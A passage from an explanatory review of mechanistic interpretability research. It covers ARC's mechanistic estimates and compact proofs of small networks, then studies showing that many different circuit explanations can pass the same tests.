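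Keane also simplified the calculation by fixing which neurons are on at each step. Each step is then linear, so the steps after the second of the two numbers multiply into a single matrix. When the largest number comes first, three directions explain 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the scores. But each pair of positions has a different matrix, and Keane had observed many of the on-off patterns by running the network. A commenter replied that estimating the accuracy would require deducing such correlations from the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk about these networks, the center's head of research still said that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult (Hilton, 2026).

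### Networks that have learned nothing

The center has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use such a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs without running it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

The calculation is short for one neuron. Suppose it has weights of 3 and 4 and no bias, and its two inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum of the inputs also follows a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. If we instead estimated this average by running the neuron on 100 random pairs of inputs, we would typically be off by about 0.3.

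In later layers the totals are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves. The algorithm therefore describes their distribution with numbers called *cumulants*, which it passes from layer to layer. The first cumulants are averages, and the second are variances and covariances. Higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

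In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic as sampling for the same error. The advantage was larger with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,700 runs of the network would take, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. In 5,700 sampled runs, an event that rare would usually not occur at all.

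None of this explains a circuit, since a random network has not learned one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after every step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm cannot identify which ones to track.

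### Proofs instead of estimates

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they get 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences right.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 7, 12, 11, the numbers therefore receive about 6, 0.2, 73 and 21 per cent of the attention, and the output is 12.

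Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. They judged each proof by how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy and by its length, which they measured as the amount of arithmetic it took. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip cases and still get a good guarantee.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
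|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the refinement below | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first proof runs the network on all 17 million sequences and requires no understanding of how it works. The second uses the fact that each number in a sequence contributes separately to the head's output. The right answer's lead over a wrong one is measured before the head divides by its total attention. If the order of the numbers is ignored, the lead on 10, 7, 12, 11 is the average of the leads on 10, 10, 12, 11 and 7, 7, 12, 11. If the network gets both of these right, it must also get 10, 7, 12, 11 right, so the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

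The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and barely on which number comes last. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them.

The refinement shows how understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof much longer. Suppose two quantities, f and g, both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number, f is 0 and g is 10, and for another, the two are swapped. Their sum is always 10, but taking the worst case for each separately guarantees a sum of only 0. If we know that g depends on almost nothing else, we can add its average for each value to f before taking the worst case, and the guarantee becomes 10. In the actual proof, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

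More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with the largest component of its singular value decomposition. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were generally higher for networks in which that component was more dominant. Gross and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

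### Errors without a pattern

In the table of proofs, the guarantee gets worse as the proofs get shorter, mainly because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost certainly still choose it, but the proof can't guarantee that.

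Gross and colleagues found that replacing the whole table of attention scores with its largest piece introduced only a small error. Simplifying each of the matrices that are multiplied to make the table would shorten the proof, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

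The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. A mechanistic estimate instead treats whatever nobody has explained as random. Mathematicians do the same informally when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies this approach to the same kind of network. Its reasoning roughly follows the second proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are. However, someone may later find a pattern in the supposed noise that makes the estimate wrong.

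Researchers have since tried to extend the proofs to larger networks. One obstacle was that people had to write each proof by hand, as they did for the verified bounds on group multiplication. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for several layers. The proof assumes that a single feature dominates the input to each neuron, so its error grows when several features act on the same neuron.

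In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied only 30 per cent of a neuron's input on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations almost as well as before. The proof still gives useful guarantees only for single MLP layers, not for the whole model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to pretrained transformers because it proves less than a complete account would. It starts with a mechanism observed on one input, such as an induction head attending to a certain token, and certifies that the mechanism persists under small changes to that input. This is stronger than a single observation, but it does not establish what the head does on other texts.

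### Prediction without understanding

Neither measure requires human understanding, so a program could satisfy either one with a proof or an estimate that no person can follow. Many researchers would hesitate to call that an explanation. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and expects an explanation of a large network to be perhaps as big as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human", with an algorithm to read it. *AlgZoo*, by the center's researchers, describes their approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

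A method can also predict a network's behaviour accurately without finding the reason for it. In 2026 the center and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, in which entrants had to predict the average activations of random networks from their weights. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. It ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, a way of taking an average that doesn't depend on how any particular network works.

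The requirement that an estimate be mechanistic is supposed to exclude such methods, but the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In the contest it relied on judgement, with separate prizes under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the methods that most improved understanding. Someone could also cheat by offering the network's accuracy as the explanation. To prevent this, the center requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

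For some purposes, an explanation that only an algorithm can use would be enough. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them. This would work whether a person or a program had found the conditions.

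People who want to understand a network can still use these measures to check their understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to test how accurate and simple an explanation is, whoever found it. The 432-parameter network shows why such a check is useful. A person can follow every step of the account of its leave-one-out maximums, but the account can't explain why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time and not 80. A person can follow the account of the ten-parameter network and also derive the error rate from it. A complete account that is also an explanation for people should allow both.

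Surprise accounting is also relevant to the MLP layers that look up athletes' sports, which Google DeepMind's team could not explain neuron by neuron. If no account of those layers has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, which nobody has shown, the table is the full explanation.

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's returning executive director, describes the center's programme as two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation of a trained network is not much harder than training it, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

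## Whether there is one correct circuit explanation

Several incompatible circuit explanations of one network can pass the same tests, and different weights can compute exactly the same function. Careful, detailed work therefore isn't guaranteed to lead everyone to the same explanation, although researchers usually write about "the" circuit for a task as if it would.

### Different weights, same function

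Some changes to a network's weights don't affect its output on any input. In an MLP layer, for example, we can put the neurons in a different order. If the matrix Π reorders a list and its transpose Πᵀ restores the original order, then

(W_out Πᵀ) ReLU(Π W_in x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A layer with 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, a number with more than 1,000 digits.

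We can also rescale a neuron, as the Alignment Research Center did in its ten-parameter network. With input weights w, bias b, output weight v and any positive number c,

(v/c) × ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = v × ReLU(w·x + b)

One version of neuron Q in the earlier toy network computes ReLU(x + y − 1) and has an output weight of −2. The network would behave identically if Q computed ReLU(2x + 2y − 2) and had an output weight of −1. This rescaling works for the ReLU but not for the smoother nonlinearity in GPT-2.

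Inside an attention head, we can change the basis in which the head writes its queries and keys. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K gives

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

so every attention score stays the same. The same trick works for values and outputs, since (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V) = W_O W_V.

A statement about weights tells us something about the computation only if it remains true after all these changes:

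| Depends on an arbitrary choice | Holds for every equivalent choice |
|---|---|
| Neuron 12 detects curves | One neuron in the layer detects curves |
| Q's weight from x is 1 | Q weights x and y equally and turns on when x + y exceeds 1 |
| Q's output weight is −2 | While Q is on, raising x by 1 lowers the output by 2 through Q |
| The third entry of a head's key marks names | The head's query–key product matches each token with itself |

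Most of the weight-level findings in earlier sections hold for every equivalent choice of weights. Elhage and colleagues took eigenvalues of whole matrix products, and Merullo and colleagues took singular vectors of them; these products are the same for every such choice. Rescaling a neuron also doesn't change the angles that Yip and colleagues compared. Claims about which weights are large are less secure when the weights belong to different neurons. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit refers to single entries of a head's keys and values, which depend on the choice of basis, but that choice is less arbitrary in a sparse model because most other bases would make its zero weights nonzero.

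### Forty-five thousand explanations of six neurons

These symmetries cause no real disagreement, because anyone can translate one set of weights into the other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more serious problem. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to check whether the field's own tests single out one explanation of a fixed network.

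Researchers search for explanations in two orders. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what algorithm it runs, as Wang and colleagues did for the task of identifying indirect objects. Others start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that respond to patching as the algorithm's variables would, as researchers did for the task of comparing two pairs of objects.

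Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. Like the toy network, it outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. When they started with the place, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that got every case right. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. When they started with the algorithm, they tried only two formulas. Both could be matched to groups of neurons so that every patch had the predicted effect, in 159 ways altogether.

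A neuron can have several labels. Neuron P in the toy network, for example, outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. P means "at least one input is on" if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and "both are on" if we count only 2. Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid interpretations of a circuit in a similar network. One neuron means "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half.

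Some of the 24 explanations barely differ. The first two are the same for all four hidden neurons and differ only in whether the output neuron uses both of its inputs. The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations there are, but "not both" and "neither" are still different claims about what a neuron represents.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began by locating a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with an algorithm. The number of explanations fell as a network was trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since such a network has less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last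 few layers alone.

The test for circuits was lenient because it required a circuit only to give the right answers, not to be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria along these lines, but report that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

### Many circuits in one language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for circuits for the indirect-object task while penalising any connection that an earlier search had used. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections.

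Chen and colleagues prove that superposition can produce such results, because many different sets of small contributions add up to nearly the same total. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to the right answer's lead, and a circuit succeeds if the lead is at least 3. Any three parts then form a successful circuit, so there are 120 circuits of that size, and many pairs of them have no part in common. The accurate description of the network is that ten parts each add 1, so none of the 120 circuits is a good explanation of it.

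Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this idea on small groups of neurons, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their values on a question about the first step often made a model give the first step's answer, such as "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and for 17 of the 28 questions where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

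A circuit can also work differently on its own than it does inside the model. Chen and colleagues found one with only three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. McDougall and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of words it attends to. In the circuit alone, nothing feeds the head's queries and keys, so it should attend about equally to every word and probably lowers "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". In the complete model, it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the right answer. Removing any one of the three connections from the complete model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31 per cent, so the model does seem to depend on them somehow.

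Circuits with different connections can represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared did at least 99 per cent as well as a full circuit. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

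Even Chen and colleagues' circuits shared a small core. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 circuits from one set of searches, and these alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy. But a shared core isn't necessarily specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were highly consistent, yet removing another task's circuit usually hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

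### When the translation does the work

Starting with an algorithm creates a different kind of ambiguity. Causal abstraction allows researchers to translate a network's activations into new variables before comparing them with the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task, given these assumptions:

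1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gets the task right.

A small example shows how the proof uses this freedom. Suppose a network with inputs x and y computes h = 2x + y and answers "yes" if h is between 0.5 and 2.5. It therefore answers "yes" when exactly one input is on, but it never computes whether both are on. It also has a spare neuron that is always 0, which gives the translation room for an extra variable. We want to show that the network follows an algorithm with a variable V for "both are on", which answers "yes" if at least one input is on and V is false.

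| Input (x, y) | h | V | Algorithm's answer if we flip V | New h that the translation supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | false | no | 9 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | false | no | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | false | no | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | true | yes | 1.7 |

The combinations of V and h after a flip never occur on real inputs, so we can translate them into any unused values of h. We choose values that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Every patch then has the predicted effect. We could do the same for an algorithm with a different intermediate variable, because the algorithm is in the translation rather than the network.

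Sutter and colleagues tested whether such translations can be learned in practice, scoring each one by how often the network and the algorithm agreed after a patch. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations of the activations matched the algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. More flexible translations, made from invertible neural networks, matched it nearly perfectly in every layer and scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

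In the language model experiments, the algorithm for the indirect-object task had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible translations matched it perfectly even to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network gets the task right.

### Four replies

The most common reply is to restrict the translations. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy decades ago, arguing that almost any physical object computes anything if we can match its states to the computation's states however we like. This is why Geiger and colleagues count only suitable translations. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear functions because they assume that networks represent features as directions. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations followed a model's ability more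 closely during training, but the researchers could not give a formal reason to prefer rotations.

Linear translations can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but has no outgoing weights. Suppose this neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and that another direction, which makes the next verb plural when positive, is −1 for both. If we treat the diagonal between the two directions as one feature, patching it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 3 along both directions. The verb direction rises from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are" instead of "is". Gender therefore appears to control whether the verb is plural, although no other part of the model uses the gender neuron. The researchers found misleading features of this kind in real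 models, on tests of grammar and two-digit addition, using linear translations slightly more flexible than rotations.

Another reply is to require that a translation work on new cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested flexible translations for the indirect-object task and found that they generalised to new examples with names seen in training, but failed when the names were new. This check is useful, but its result depends on how different the new cases are.

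Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two equally successful explanations is true. But explanations that agree on every case tested may disagree elsewhere, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. This matters if a regulator relies on one of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and concludes that circuit evidence does not survive such changes.

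In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid choosing an explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 0 means the model's own variants are always the closer match, and a score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the models.

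They tested this on models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models of each. Models with the same procedure scored high when compared with each other. Models with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and sorting models scored 0.01 against counting models. On the indirect-object task, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

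The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it doesn't identify the algorithm the models share, and for language models, researchers need a known circuit to make the variants. If many circuits pass the usual tests, the score may depend on which one the researchers start from.

### What the weights settle

Examining the weights resolves several of these disputes. We can see that P computes x + y, so we no longer have to choose between "at least one" and "both". We can also see that all ten parts in the example above contribute to the answer, and that the gender neuron has no outgoing connections.

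But there are many ways to summarise a list of weights. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of the two singular pieces described earlier. It is also the sum of a matrix of ones and two matrices that each copy one entry of the input. Anyone who splits weights into pieces therefore needs a further rule to select one set of them, and the ambiguity shifts from what the network computes to how best to describe that computation.

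This ambiguity is milder because two exact descriptions of the same weights must agree about every input and every edit to those weights. Circuits or algorithms that pass the same patching tests can still disagree. The Clock and the Pizza, for instance, make different predictions, so researchers could test which formula fitted a network better.

Most descriptions of trained networks are approximate, so two descriptions of the same network can make conflicting predictions. Researchers can look for an input or an edit that tells them apart, as inputs of 0.8 do for the two versions of Q. If both descriptions pass every such test, researchers can use surprise accounting to choose the one that leaves fewer coincidences unexplained. Nobody has yet made that comparison for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which may be ten separate neurons with similar weights or ten points on a single loop.
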